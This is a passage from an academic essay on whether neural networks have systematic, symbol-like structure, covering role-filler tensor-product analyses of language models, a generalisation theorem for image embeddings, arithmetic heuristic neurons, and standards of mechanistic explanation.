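This is a clear case of a common cause, but the network still had gaps during training. For about 9,000 steps, it handled most sums with variables but failed whenever the variable b came second, a combination missing from its training data. The block could add b's value, but the attention heads did not fetch it. In another run, the variable that lagged was k, and only when it came first. A shared component connects abilities only once the right information reaches it, and the network had to learn to fetch that information separately for some variables.

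### One explanation or two?

The shortcut and the general mechanism in Wu's network are separate mechanisms, because they developed at different times, use different routes and fail under different conditions. Whether we need both depends on what we want to explain. A correct answer to a particular program may be due mainly to one of them. To explain the overall score, we need both, along with an account of how the general mechanism overrides the shortcut. Wu and colleagues show that this override happens but don't explain how.

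A functional account explains part of this without any patching. The shortcuts developed because training rewarded correct answers and many answers were on early lines. We would also expect trouble with programs of a different kind. But we couldn't predict from this account that the first-line shortcut would survive while the second-line one faded, or that a change in length would affect only first-line answers.

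Mixtures of mechanisms may be common. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, trained transformers on algebra problems in which symbols have no fixed meaning. The transformers consistently learned three mechanisms. One copies the answer from a fact with the same two symbols in the opposite order, another recognises the element that leaves others unchanged (as 0 does in addition), and a third narrows down the possible answers by tracking which symbols belong to the same system.

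Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, put several mechanisms into one formula. They studied nine language models with lists of up to 20 groups of items, such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam". Position was reliable near the beginning and end of a list but not in the middle. There the models relied more on a lexical mechanism, which uses the name in the question to find the item that goes with it, and a reflexive mechanism, which points directly to the answer's own token. The formula gives each candidate answer i a score:

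Y_i = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex[i_L] · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref[i_R] · 1{i = i_R}

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups picked out by the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, whose width σ depends on the position. Each 1{...} equals 1 for the group named in the brackets and 0 for every other, and the weights w determine how much each mechanism counts. The researchers tested the formula on a small Gemma model, using swaps to make the three mechanisms favour different answers. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the formula's predictions scored about 0.95. Predictions from position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating every answer as equally likely.

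The formula is a single model of three mechanisms and predicts how they combine, but for lists of 20 it needs 44 fitted numbers, and it doesn't explain why those numbers have the values they do. All three mechanisms still depend on which items go together, so a classicist could accept them as different ways of using the same bindings. By contrast, the first-line shortcut in Wu's network supplies the same digit whichever variable the question names.

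## Role and filler structure in large language models

The mechanisms traced so far concern how a network retrieves one item. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) instead looked for an equation that would reproduce a network's internal vectors as a whole. They hypothesise that ordinary networks learn to store structured information as tensor products without being designed to. Smolensky, one of the co-authors, proposed these sums of role-filler pairs in 1990.

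### Replacing a network's vectors with an equation

The method, called DISCOVER, starts with a trained network and a guess about the roles and fillers in its input. For "cats chase dogs", the fillers might be the three words and the roles subject, verb and object. The equation is:

E = W(Σ_i f_i ⊗ r_i) + b

The sum in brackets is Smolensky's formula, W is a matrix and b is a fixed vector. The researchers adjust W, b and the filler and role vectors to make E as close as possible to the vector the network produces for the same input. They then replace the network's vector with E on new inputs and run the rest of the network. If the answer is still right, E contains the information the rest of the network needs to produce it.

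The matrix W allows for networks that store the structure in a rotated or stretched form. Suppose A, B and C are coded as 1, 2 and 3, so that the two-letter list CA is (3, 1). If W turns (x, y) into (x + y, x − y), CA becomes (4, 2) and AC becomes (4, −2). Each number now depends on both letters, but C in first place always contributes (3, 3), and A in second place always contributes (1, −1).

Sutter and colleagues proved that a flexible enough alignment map can find almost any algorithm in almost any network, so it matters that this equation strictly constrains the vectors. For example, if the roles are positions counted from the left, the vector for QMZ minus the vector for QS plus the vector for VS must equal the vector for VMZ. Many ways of storing a list would violate this constraint.

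McCoy and colleagues first tried the method on ten copies of a small recurrent network that reads a list of letters one at a time and writes it in reverse. They compared five sets of roles. In the list Q M Z C, the role of M could be its position from the left (second), its position from the right (third), both positions together, or its neighbours ("between Q and Z"). In the fifth set, every letter has the same role, which would mean that the vector doesn't store order. When the roles combined both positions, the substituted vectors gave the right output at least 99.98% of the time in every copy. Positions from the right did nearly as well. Positions from the left did badly, as one might expect because the network starts writing from the right-hand end.

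### Small networks

The researchers then trained four network designs on copying, reversing and interleaving, which turns Q M Z V R into Q R M V Z. One design was a transformer whose second half could read only a single vector, which therefore had to hold the whole list. Two-directional roles worked in all 12 combinations of design and task. Average accuracy over ten copies of each network was above 0.99 in every combination except the restricted transformer on reversing, where it was 0.973.

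Roles based on two-directional positions did better than roles based on neighbours in every case, even though there are only 21 such positions and 729 possible pairs of neighbours, so a larger choice of roles doesn't explain their success. When the networks had to sort letters into alphabetical order, for which the original order is irrelevant, the equation that ignores order worked fairly well, so networks seem to rely on positions mainly when the task requires them.

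Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, fitted the same kind of equation to recurrent networks that copy or reverse six numbers. The equation accounted for about 94% of the variation in the networks' vectors. When its output replaced those vectors, the networks still gave the right answer 99.97% of the time, so most of the variation it missed was of little use to the rest of the network.

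They also show that the equation explains why arithmetic on vectors can solve analogies. The vector for 2 1 7, minus the one for 3 1 0, plus the one for 3 5 0, should give the vector for 2 5 7, because 3 5 0 differs from 3 1 0 only in having a 5 instead of a 1 in second position. The vector nearest to the result was the right one in 99.2% of such tests. On this account, a linear probe that reads off the second number is just unbinding it.

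### Sentences in seven language models

A language model has a separate vector for every token at every layer, so it isn't obvious which one would hold a sentence. McCoy and colleagues chose the vector at the full stop, the first position at which a model has read the whole sentence. They trained another transformer to reconstruct the preceding words from it, and counted only word-for-word matches as correct. The reconstructions were always correct for sentences like "The spy helped the poet", typically correct more than 85% of the time for lists of three to five nouns, and typically correct more than half the time for complex sentences.

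The researchers then gave this decoder the equation's vectors in place of the originals. In seven models, including versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen, the substitutes worked about as well as the originals for lists and perfectly for the simple sentences. For complex sentences, two-directional positions worked better than grammatical roles, even when the decoder was trained to write out a grammatical analysis, so full stops seem to store word order more than grammar.

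These results show what a decoder can read from the vectors, but not what the models use, because the decoder was a new network. The equation can also fit the vectors loosely. Zhang and McCoy report that it explained over 90% of the variation in models built to represent whole sentences, but they guarantee only a little over 60% for the full-stop vectors of ordinary language models.

Role structure is also not available in every part of a model's activation vector. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested a small part of the activations that earlier work had linked to the concepts a model is ready to put into words. In three models, a probe on the full vector at the end of a sentence could tell who did what to whom about 98% of the time. A probe on the small part alone was right 57% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Someone reading only this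 part might learn that a sentence was about a doctor, a nurse and treatment, but not who treated whom.

Even the probes on full vectors failed when tested on a pair of people they had not been trained on. This could happen even if the roles were shared across pairs. With tensor products, swapping the doctor and the nurse changes the vector by (doctor − nurse) ⊗ (agent − patient), while swapping a driver and a passenger changes it by (driver − passenger) ⊗ (agent − patient). These changes can point in different directions, so a linear probe that detects one may miss the other.

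### Arithmetic, logic, code and grammar

To find out what a model itself relies on, McCoy and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20b, OpenAI's open-weight language model. They gave it six tasks: calculating sums such as 7 + −6 × 3, solving syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and turning sentences into the passive, the present tense or a question. They did not change the vectors for the instructions and worked examples, since these were the same every time. They replaced the vectors for the rest of the input at every layer, then let the model write its answer.

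The best roles were specific to each task and had two parts, a word's own role and the place where it is stored. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector at "poet" has to hold both "poet" and the earlier words, so "spy" gets a role that means "subject noun, as stored at the object noun". With these roles, the model's accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of its normal level on every task, with the largest drop in arithmetic. Normal accuracy was 76% on syllogisms and at least about 94% on the other tasks. Roles that let each vector hold only its own token did worse, which suggests that the vectors combine several role-filler pairs.

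The equation adds a separate contribution for each role-filler pair. It has no term that depends on two fillers jointly, such as the product of −6 and 3. So the substituted vectors supply the parts of an arithmetic problem and their positions, and the model still has to calculate the answer as it writes.

### Editing one role or filler

If the equation is right, a researcher should be able to change one part of a vector by subtracting one role-filler pair and adding another, just as Bill can replace Ann as the lover in a tensor product. McCoy and colleagues made such edits to the network's own vectors, using the equation only to calculate the change.

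Given −2 + 3 × −4, GPT-OSS should answer −14. Changing the 3 to an 8 inside the model should change the answer to −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. The researchers could also change a role and keep the filler. Starting from "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted "polite" as an adjective of the object and added it as an adjective of the subject. The model then answered as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". In the present-tense task, moving an adjective worked 98.0% of the time, moving a relative clause 95.8%, and moving a prepositional phrase 89.2%. The average success rate over 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%.

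Such edits might change only a word's place in the sequence. To check this, the researchers used pairs of sentences like these:

- The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.

Moving "popular" to the librarian takes it from fifth to eighth place in both sentences. But in the first it moves from a phrase about the subject to the object, and in the second it moves from the object to a phrase about the object. If only word order mattered, the edit calculated for one sentence should also work in the other. For this pair, the matching edits always worked and the swapped ones never did. The contrast was weaker for sentences with relative clauses, where the wrong edit succeeded up to 61% of the time. Grammar clearly matters to the edits, but word order may contribute too.

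In GPT-OSS, editing the vector at a word's own position was nearly enough to replace that word with another. Moving a word worked much less well unless the researchers also edited the vectors of other tokens. A word's identity is therefore fairly local, while its role is spread over the sentence.

These edits are stronger evidence than a successful swap found by distributed alignment search, because that method trains its map to make swaps succeed. McCoy and colleagues trained the equation only to reproduce vectors, so its success in changing the model's answers confirmed a prediction it had not been trained to satisfy.

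### Pairs withheld from the equation

A network could pass all these tests without reusing any parts. It might have one vector for cats-as-subject and an unrelated one for cats-as-object, an arrangement Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised in their discussion of John-as-agent and John-as-patient. With enough dimensions, the equation can fit such a network by representing each pair separately.

McCoy and colleagues therefore withheld some pairs while fitting the equation. For example, they might fit it without any list that has C in third place, then use it to predict the vector for such a list from C in other places and other letters in third place. The network under study had already trained on these lists, so this tests how it stores pairs, not whether it can handle new ones. To check this reasoning, the researchers built a network with a random, unrelated vector for every pair. The equation reproduced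 that network's behaviour well on the pairs used in fitting and failed completely on the withheld ones.

They compared the results with a demanding baseline. Suppose the list is A M C D Q W, and the equation has never received A, C or D in these places. Even if the equation can't predict the vectors for those pairs, a decoder might place M, Q and W correctly and know which three letters are left. It would then guess their order correctly one time in six, because three letters can fill three places in 3! = 6 ways. For n withheld letter-place pairs, the baseline is 1/n!. With one withheld pair it equals 1, so only examples with two or more can provide evidence of shared parts.

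The equation clearly beat this baseline for 11 of the 12 combinations of small network and task, at least when several pairs were new. It also beat the baseline for all seven language models, except in some of their first layers. For GPT-OSS, it succeeded on every task except arithmetic. In the runs used to tune the method, accuracy on examples with two withheld pairs was 0.94 for syllogisms, 1.00 for code and the three grammatical tasks, and 0.43 for arithmetic, compared with a baseline of 0.5.

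Substitution and editing had both worked well for arithmetic, so the failure there shows that neither is enough to establish that a model reuses the same parts. The failure may have occurred because there are few digits to learn from and the researchers had withheld three of the nine non-zero digits from each position. Still, there is so far no good evidence against separately stored pairs for arithmetic.

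The positive results also depend on a penalty that discourages the equation from using more dimensions than it needs. When five pairs were withheld, accuracy on full stops in three language models was 0.00 without the penalty and between 0.86 and 0.90 with it. The results still hold, because the penalty only steers the fit towards shared parts, and the researchers tested it on different pairs from those they had used to set its strength. But a failure on withheld pairs may come from the fitting procedure.

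### What the equation leaves open

The researchers choose the roles, and a good fit doesn't show that a network uses exactly those roles. Two-directional positions contain all the information in positions from the left, so an equation with two-directional roles would also fit a network that encoded only positions from the left. They use the same roles at every layer of GPT-OSS, although different layers probably store different information. Several rival schemes for binding roles to fillers in vectors are special cases of the same equation, so the method can't distinguish between them either.

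The equation also doesn't explain how a network produces its vectors or what later layers do with them. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that GPT-OSS ever computes a tensor product. Yang and colleagues (2025) address the processing in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They describe attention heads in early layers that convert tokens into abstract variables, based on the relations between the tokens. Heads in middle layers then continue a pattern over these variables, and heads in later layers retrieve the value of the variable that should come next. These heads resemble the circuits that match positions and then fetch a colour or a drink. A full account would have to connect such heads to the equation.

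### Do networks replace, implement or approximate symbols?

The eliminative view, one of three common views of how networks relate to symbol systems, holds that the success of networks makes symbols dispensable in theories of the mind. Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, describes this as replacing talk of symbol manipulation with descriptions of interconnected nodes, and questions whether such models can explain how people apply a general rule to unfamiliar cases. *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code* (2026) leans towards the eliminative view, arguing that rule-based systems were adequate for well-defined problems but not for natural language, where meaning depends heavily on context, and that language models succeed by statistical learning instead.

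McCoy and colleagues answer that networks without built-in symbols have turned out to contain them implicitly, and that changing these symbols changes what the networks do. This is a good reply to anyone who infers from a network's design that it has no symbols. It is a weaker reply to the claim about natural language, because they acknowledge that a simple symbolic program could do all their tasks perfectly, so they have tested networks only where symbols were most likely to be useful.

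Fodor and Pylyshyn hold the implementational view, on which a network that behaves like a symbol system does so by implementing one. Smolensky (1988) rejects this view in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* because he counts a symbolic account as implemented only if it is exact.

Smolensky defends a position between these two, which he calls limitivism: a symbolic account is approximately true of a network and becomes exact only in some limit. He compares such an account to Newtonian mechanics, which is false if quantum theory is true but is still needed to explain how ordinary objects move. He argues that a higher-level theory can explain what happens in certain conditions if the lower-level theory implies that the higher-level laws hold approximately in those conditions.

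One reason McCoy and colleagues favour limitivism is that their substitutions and edits usually but not always worked. The average of 0.903 is higher than it would be if the symbols made no difference, but they think it is too low for a true symbol system. But the failures could also come from the equation. If the researchers chose slightly wrong roles or fitted the vectors imperfectly, edits would sometimes fail even in a network whose symbols were exact.

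Their other reason is that, surprisingly, the decoder did better on complex sentences with the equation's vectors for full stops than with the real ones it had trained on. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, its accuracy was 0.96 with the equation's vectors and 0.71 with the model's own. McCoy and colleagues infer that the real vectors have the same structure in a noisy form, and that the equation removes the noise. This is plausible, since the decoder could hardly have learned to use a structure that was absent from its training data. However, the equation has an advantage because it receives every word and its position directly, while the model has to carry them all to the full stop and may lose some. The comparison supports the idea that symbols are inexact in these particular vectors, but it doesn't show how exact they are where GPT-OSS uses them to answer a question.

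By Smolensky's own standard, limitivism also requires, beyond a good fit, an explanation of why the symbolic account is nearly right and when it will fail, derived from the network's weights or from how it learned them. Physicists can give a comparable explanation for Newtonian mechanics. For language models, researchers have measured the approximation but have not yet derived it.

### Is an approximate constituent enough?

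Fodor and McLaughlin would not accept these role-filler pairs as classical constituents, because "polite" as an adjective of the object is not a separate piece of any vector. It contributes to every number in the vector and, in GPT-OSS, to the vectors of many tokens. If constituents must instead have the right effects, the edits largely satisfy that requirement. Changing the filler or the role while holding the rest fixed usually changes the answer in the way one would expect from the content.

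Proponents of the classical argument also want to know why there are no minds with only one of two related thoughts. The equation can represent both, as Guarini said of tensor products in general, but a network may have such structure only for the combinations in its training data. Similar structure appeared in so many networks that training seems to favour it when a task depends on order. This is evidence that networks reliably tend to develop the structure, but it doesn't show that they must.

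A classicist can accept the approximation. In a commentary on Smolensky's article, the philosophers Andrew Woodfield and Adam Morton argue that a brain might really contain a symbol system even if theories of that system are only approximately true of people, because human performance usually falls short of an ideal.

Whether the same defence works for networks depends on the pattern of their deviations. If an edit is equally likely to fail whichever word it involves, the failures look like noise around a real constituent. If edits fail mostly for certain words in certain roles, those words don't contribute the same content wherever they occur, as constituents must. McCoy and colleagues leave both possibilities open, and suggest that some deviations may help a network combine strict rules with the looser statistical patterns of language. Breaking down the failed edits by filler and role could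 distinguish the two cases, which an average success rate can't do.

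## Whether structured representations are necessary or sufficient for generalisation

McCoy and colleagues found role-filler structure in almost every network they examined. This does not settle whether such structure is necessary or sufficient for a network to generalise.

### A theorem about image models

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, prove a result about need. They study models that turn an image into a vector, called an embedding. For each attribute of the image, such as its colour or shape, a linear read-out takes a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers and decides the value from the total. If the read-outs generalise to every combination of attributes, then under certain conditions each embedding must be a sum, with one vector for each attribute:

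z(colour, shape) = u(colour) + v(shape)

The change from one colour to the other must also be at right angles to the change from one shape to the other. The conditions are:

- Each attribute has two possible values.
- The encoder, which produces the embeddings, stays fixed. Gradient descent with a standard classification loss trains the read-outs on some of the combinations.
- The read-outs get every combination right, including those left out of their training, whichever permitted training set they had. (This implies a further condition, that the read-outs have room for every combination.)
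- The read-outs give the same probabilities whichever permitted training set they had. Uselis and colleagues call this stability.

With k attributes, a permitted training set is either any 2^(k−1) + 1 combinations (one more than half of them) or one combination plus the k others that differ from it in a single attribute. With two attributes, both rules allow any three of the four combinations.

Here are three ways an encoder might place four images in a two-number embedding.

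| Arrangement | Red square | Blue square | Red circle | Blue circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Slanted | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 2) | (4, 2) |
| Stretched | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (2.5, 2) |

After enough training, gradient descent puts the boundary between red and blue as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Suppose the training set lacks the blue square. In the rectangle, both red images have a first number of 0 and the blue circle has 2, so the boundary is at 1. The blue square also has 2, so it is correctly classified as blue. The boundary is the same whichever image is missing.

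The slanted embeddings are also sums, but changing the shape adds (2, 2), which is not at right angles to the (2, 0) added by changing the colour. The nearest red and blue training images are now the two circles, so the boundary is where the first number equals 3. The blue square's first number is 2, so it is classified as red. Subtracting the second number from the first would separate the colours correctly, giving 0 for both red images and 2 for both blue ones, but training on these three images does not find this read-out.

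The stretched embeddings are not sums, because a sum would put the blue circle at (2, 2). Read-outs trained on any three of these images still classify the fourth correctly by both colour and shape. But the colour boundary is unstable, because it is at 1 when the blue circle is left out of training and at 1.25 when the blue square is left out.

The theorem depends heavily on stability, because correct generalisation alone does not guarantee that embeddings are sums. Uselis and colleagues give examples of linear read-outs that classify perfectly from embeddings that are not sums. Their proof uses stability as follows. In any set of three images, one colour occurs only once, and that image must lie exactly at the edge of the gap between the colours. Each of the four images is in this position in some training set. If the read-out is the same for every training set, as stability requires, all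 four images must lie exactly at the edge, and Uselis and colleagues show that this is possible only if changing the colour always moves the embedding by the same amount in the same direction. They accept that stability is an idealisation.

### Measurements on real models

Uselis and colleagues then measured how close existing models come to this ideal. They tested image encoders from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families on pictures that vary systematically in attributes such as an object's colour, shape, size and position. Sums of one vector per attribute accounted for 40% to 60% of the relevant variation in the embeddings, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. Changing different attributes moved the embeddings in nearly perpendicular directions. The similarity between these directions averaged 0.09 to 0.12 on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (parallel), compared with 0.32 for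 an encoder with random weights.

Encoders whose embeddings were closer to sums also did better on combinations missing from the read-outs' training data. We would expect this if the structure matters, but it is a correlation across models, and many of the attributes had more than two values, a case the proof does not cover. The theorem also assumes perfect success, so it doesn't predict how much structure a partly successful model should have. The stretched arrangement shows that a model can depart from the ideal without making any mistakes.

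### What the theorem leaves open

Uselis and colleagues' result covers only linear read-outs, because a powerful enough read-out could memorise the answers and make almost any encoder appear compositional. Sutter and colleagues' theorem about alignment maps raises the same concern. If a network has several layers after the embedding, one can count all but the last as part of the encoder. Uselis and colleagues' result then applies to the vectors just before the final layer, and earlier layers could be organised quite differently.

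It is also unclear how much the theorem implies about language. As Uselis and colleagues acknowledge, a list of attributes does not show which attribute belongs to which object. We could treat "lover" and "beloved" as two attributes, each with Ann and Bill as possible values. The theorem would then require one vector for Ann as lover and another for Ann as beloved, but the two vectors need not have anything in common. So even if the theorem extended to sentences, it would not rule out the unrelated representations of John-as-agent and John-as-patient that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised.

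Fodor and Pylyshyn derive systematic generalisation from structured representations. The theorem supports the reverse inference, from successful generalisation to structured representations, but only for this kind of model and training. Vegner and colleagues thought that inference was available only to people who already accepted the classical argument. The theorem doesn't explain the success, because it shows that the model must have structured representations but not how it acquired them.

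Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse. In the same setting, if the embeddings are sums and the changes are at right angles, the read-outs will generalise. Here the structure explains why a read-out trained on three images gets the fourth right. But both proofs take the fourth embedding as given, so they don't explain why an encoder that has never trained on a blue circle would put one at (2, 2).

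### Orderly vectors for familiar words only

McCoy and colleagues use a thought experiment to show how an encoder could fail at this. Word2vec, a program from 2013, learns a vector for each word in its vocabulary. Its best-known result is that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". Later researchers questioned such results, but McCoy and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that they hold.

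Suppose word2vec represents "man" as (1, 0), "woman" as (1, 1), "uncle" as (2, 0), "aunt" as (2, 1) and "king" as (3, 0). To fit the pattern, "queen" should be (3, 1). But word2vec is a lookup table where each word has its own numbers, and training adjusts them separately. If "queen" never occurs in the training text, its entry keeps the random numbers it started with, say (−0.4, 0.7). The other five words are perfectly structured, but the program has no procedure for working out the sixth.

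Aizawa objected to the classical argument on the grounds that a symbol system with constituents can still have gaps in its systematicity if its rules are odd enough. In word2vec, a missing training example is enough to cause a gap.

A transformer differs from a lookup table in this sense because it computes the vector for a noun in object position from the noun's own vector, so the result for a new combination is not random. But the layers that compute it learned from particular examples and may work properly only for those. This happened in the small network that Exoo and colleagues trained to add, which could add the value of the variable b long before it could fetch that value from every position. McCoy and colleagues leave open whether the same thing explains failures in larger networks, since they did not design their tests on withheld pairs to settle that question.

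### The hedgehog, and what came after it

Kim and Linzen's 2020 test includes a common-noun version of McCoy and colleagues' behavioural example, with "hedgehog" in place of "Lina". "Hedgehog" appears only as a subject in training but as an object in the test, both in simple sentences and in embedded clauses, as in "A girl said that Emma called the hedgehog". Kim and Linzen cite evidence that children can use a noun in a new role at 20 months. The networks they tested scored 96% to 99% on new sentences of familiar types, but only 16% to 35% across all 21 types of new combination.

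Small transformers later succeeded on many single-word types, so the failures of 2020 did not mark a fixed limit. But success on these types may not require much structure. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) points out that the sentence's grammatical structure is already familiar here, so a network only has to learn to fill fixed templates.

Wei (2026), in *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization*, notes that 18 of the 21 types are of this kind. SLOG, a successor to the test, has 17 types, all involving new grammatical structures. Two older language models, T5 and LLaMA, scored about 40% on SLOG. Wei compares them with parsers in which a neural network labels each word and fixed rules then assemble the labelled words into a meaning. These parsers have structure built in, so they are a good test of whether structure is sufficient for generalisation.

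One such system, AM-Parser, scored 70.8% overall. It was almost perfect on deeply nested phrases but got 0% on two types of sentence. Wei attributes these failures to AM-Parser's rules, which ignore word order. Wei's own rules specify whether a word combines with something to its left or right, and with them the score on one of those types rose to 96.9%.

But Wei's parser scored only 18.8% on sentences with three nested clauses, such as "Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced", even though its rules can handle any depth. With the right labels, the rules recover the correct meaning 99.92% of the time, so nearly all the errors must come from the labelling. When Wei kept the rules but used a stronger network, the score on these sentences rose to 81.9% and the overall score rose from 75.9% to 90.7%, though scores on the nested sentences still varied widely between runs. Symbolic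 rules therefore did not produce generalisation unless the network also labelled new sentences correctly.

### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Some networks do well over a wide range of cases without following any general rule. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models answer problems such as "226 − 68 =". They used only numbers that each model reads as single tokens, which meant numbers up to 1,000 for their main model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The models compute the answer in feed-forward blocks in the middle and later layers, where about 200 neurons per block, or 1.5% of the neurons in each, are enough to produce it.

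Each of these neurons follows a simple heuristic. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of every number in that range. Others respond to a remainder, a pattern of digits, or the size of one of the two numbers. Suppose a second neuron raises the scores of numbers that end in 8, which in that range are 158, 168 and 178. If a third raises the scores of numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, only the right answer, 158, would get a higher score from all three.

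When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on the problems that heuristic applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy on other problems usually fell by less. With no neurons switched off, more heuristic neurons applied, on average, to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, so a shortage of heuristics does not explain those mistakes. The neurons' combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker on the problems it got wrong.

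The heuristics carry over between different ways of writing a problem. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems, and found a core of neurons that the models used for all three formats. When a model succeeded in one format but failed in another, they copied these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This repaired over 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% of those in multiplication.

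Naganna and colleagues conclude that most failures come from different states of one shared circuit, not from separate circuits. The repairs show that these neurons can deliver an answer in more than one format. But many of them represent the result of the calculation, so copying them may supply the answer. Copying them does not show what went wrong earlier, for instance whether the right numbers reached these neurons.

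### How broad is broad enough?

About half a million subtraction problems use numbers from 0 to 1,000 and have a non-negative result. Nikankin and colleagues' main model handles them with about 3,200 important neurons, so it cannot have one neuron for each problem. The number of problems a model can handle is still a poor measure of systematicity, because a large enough lookup table would cover every problem too.

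A more useful question is which abilities share a heuristic. A neuron that responds only to the result of an addition helps equally with 226 + 68 and 68 + 226, but one that responds when the first number is between 200 and 250 helps only with 226 + 68. In Davies's terms, each heuristic is a common cause relative to some pattern of abilities, but that pattern may be defined by a range of numbers and have nothing to do with how the parts of a problem can be rearranged. A model that relied mostly on heuristics of the second kind could easily get one sum right and its reverse wrong.

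A collection of heuristics could therefore reasonably count as systematic within a domain if it leaves no gaps between related problems there, and if the overlap among the heuristics explains why. The Llama models fall short of this. The one with 8 billion parameters got 96.9% of multiplications right as code, 75.4% as symbols and 65.3% as word problems, although the calculations were the same. (These models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the scores are no guide to current ones.)

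Even a collection without gaps would give us no reason to expect it to work outside its domain. Someone who adds in columns and carries can add numbers of any length, but a set of neurons for results between 0 and 1,000 doesn't help produce a result of 4,000. Nikankin and colleagues note that models which read numbers one digit at a time might work differently, since the method people use depends on separating the digits.

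### Explaining success with a new filler

An explanation in terms of structure therefore also needs a process that works for new fillers. To avoid merely restating that the network generalises, we have to describe this process without mentioning its success on the new case. Suppose an attention head copies nouns into the object slot by multiplying their vectors by a matrix M, and training has made it copy the nouns v₁, v₂ and so on exactly, so that Mv₁ = v₁, Mv₂ = v₂ and so on. M must then also copy any weighted sum of those vectors:

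M(a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + ...) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + ...

If the vector for "hedgehog" is such a sum, the head will copy it correctly even though it has never copied that word before. If part of the vector points in another direction, training has not determined what happens to that part. The network must also direct the head to the right word, which it can do for a new noun only if its way of finding the object does not depend on which noun is there.

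The explanation also has to cover why training produces such a process. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that they leave open how role-filler structure arises during training. *Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework* (2026) starts from the data and works out, for each type of new case in Kim and Linzen's test, which things a learner would have to treat as the same to get those cases right. For "hedgehog", it would be enough to treat the word like the many nouns that appear in both positions. This analysis doesn't explain why gradient descent would lead a transformer to do so.

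The copying head suggests one possible reason. If vectors have 300 numbers, a head that has learned to copy 300 nouns with linearly independent vectors must copy any other noun too, while learning only 20 such nouns leaves it largely free to treat others differently. If real networks work this way, reducing the number of different nouns in object position, while keeping the number of sentences the same, should make the networks fail on new nouns. They should fail first on nouns whose vectors are least like weighted sums of the remaining nouns' vectors.

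## Which explanatory standard interpretability should adopt

The account of how an attention head might copy a new noun combines a mechanism (a matrix that copies vectors) with a fact about training (the variety of nouns the head was trained on). Interpretability researchers, who try to explain trained networks, disagree about which of these an explanation needs. Some require a causal mechanism, while others accept, at least for many purposes, an account of what the network computes and why it came to compute it. Several philosophers think the answer depends on what one wants to know.

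### The case for requiring mechanisms

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as the search for model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable explanations of neural networks.

A model-level explanation is about the network alone. A language model only assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, while a chatbot also includes software that picks a token and may run searches or call other programs, so an explanation of the whole chatbot's behaviour is not model-level.

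An ontic explanation refers only to things that exist. Suppose someone says that the aether pushed a bottle, which then pushed a pen off a desk. This describes a chain of causes, but it isn't ontic because there is no aether. An ontic explanation of a network must use variables that are real features of its processing, not just variables that help people make predictions.

A causal-mechanistic explanation follows a process from cause to effect without gaps. The law that metals expand when heated predicts that a metal rod will lengthen when heated, but it does not describe the process. The causal-mechanistic explanation is that heating makes the rod's atoms vibrate more vigorously and so move further apart. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also exclude explanations by purpose, such as "the heart exists to pump blood".

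An explanation is falsifiable if some possible result would show it to be wrong, such as an intervention failing to change the output as predicted.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful over a given set of inputs if the intermediate states it describes also closely match the network's activations at each layer. A functional specification can meet only the first condition, but a functional analysis can meet the second once someone has located its steps in the network. This fits Piccinini and Craver's view that functional analyses are incomplete mechanistic explanations.

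Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the definition to mark out a field of research, not to suggest that other kinds of interpretability are useless. They also accept that the right level of precision depends on the purpose, since roughly steering a model requires less detail than guaranteeing its safety.

Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a practical reason to look for mechanisms: a network usually has too many possible inputs to test them all. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Researchers found that CLIP classified an apple as a phone when they stuck a label reading "phone" on it, a mistake that ordinary reliability tests had not predicted. They also found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text, which explained the mistake and made similar ones easy to predict. Anyone could have tried the label without looking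 inside CLIP, but knowing about the neurons gives a reason to try it.

Kästner and Crook concede that simpler methods are enough to explain some individual outputs. They also say that finding a mechanism may be worth the effort only when the stakes are high.

### Functional accounts and pluralism

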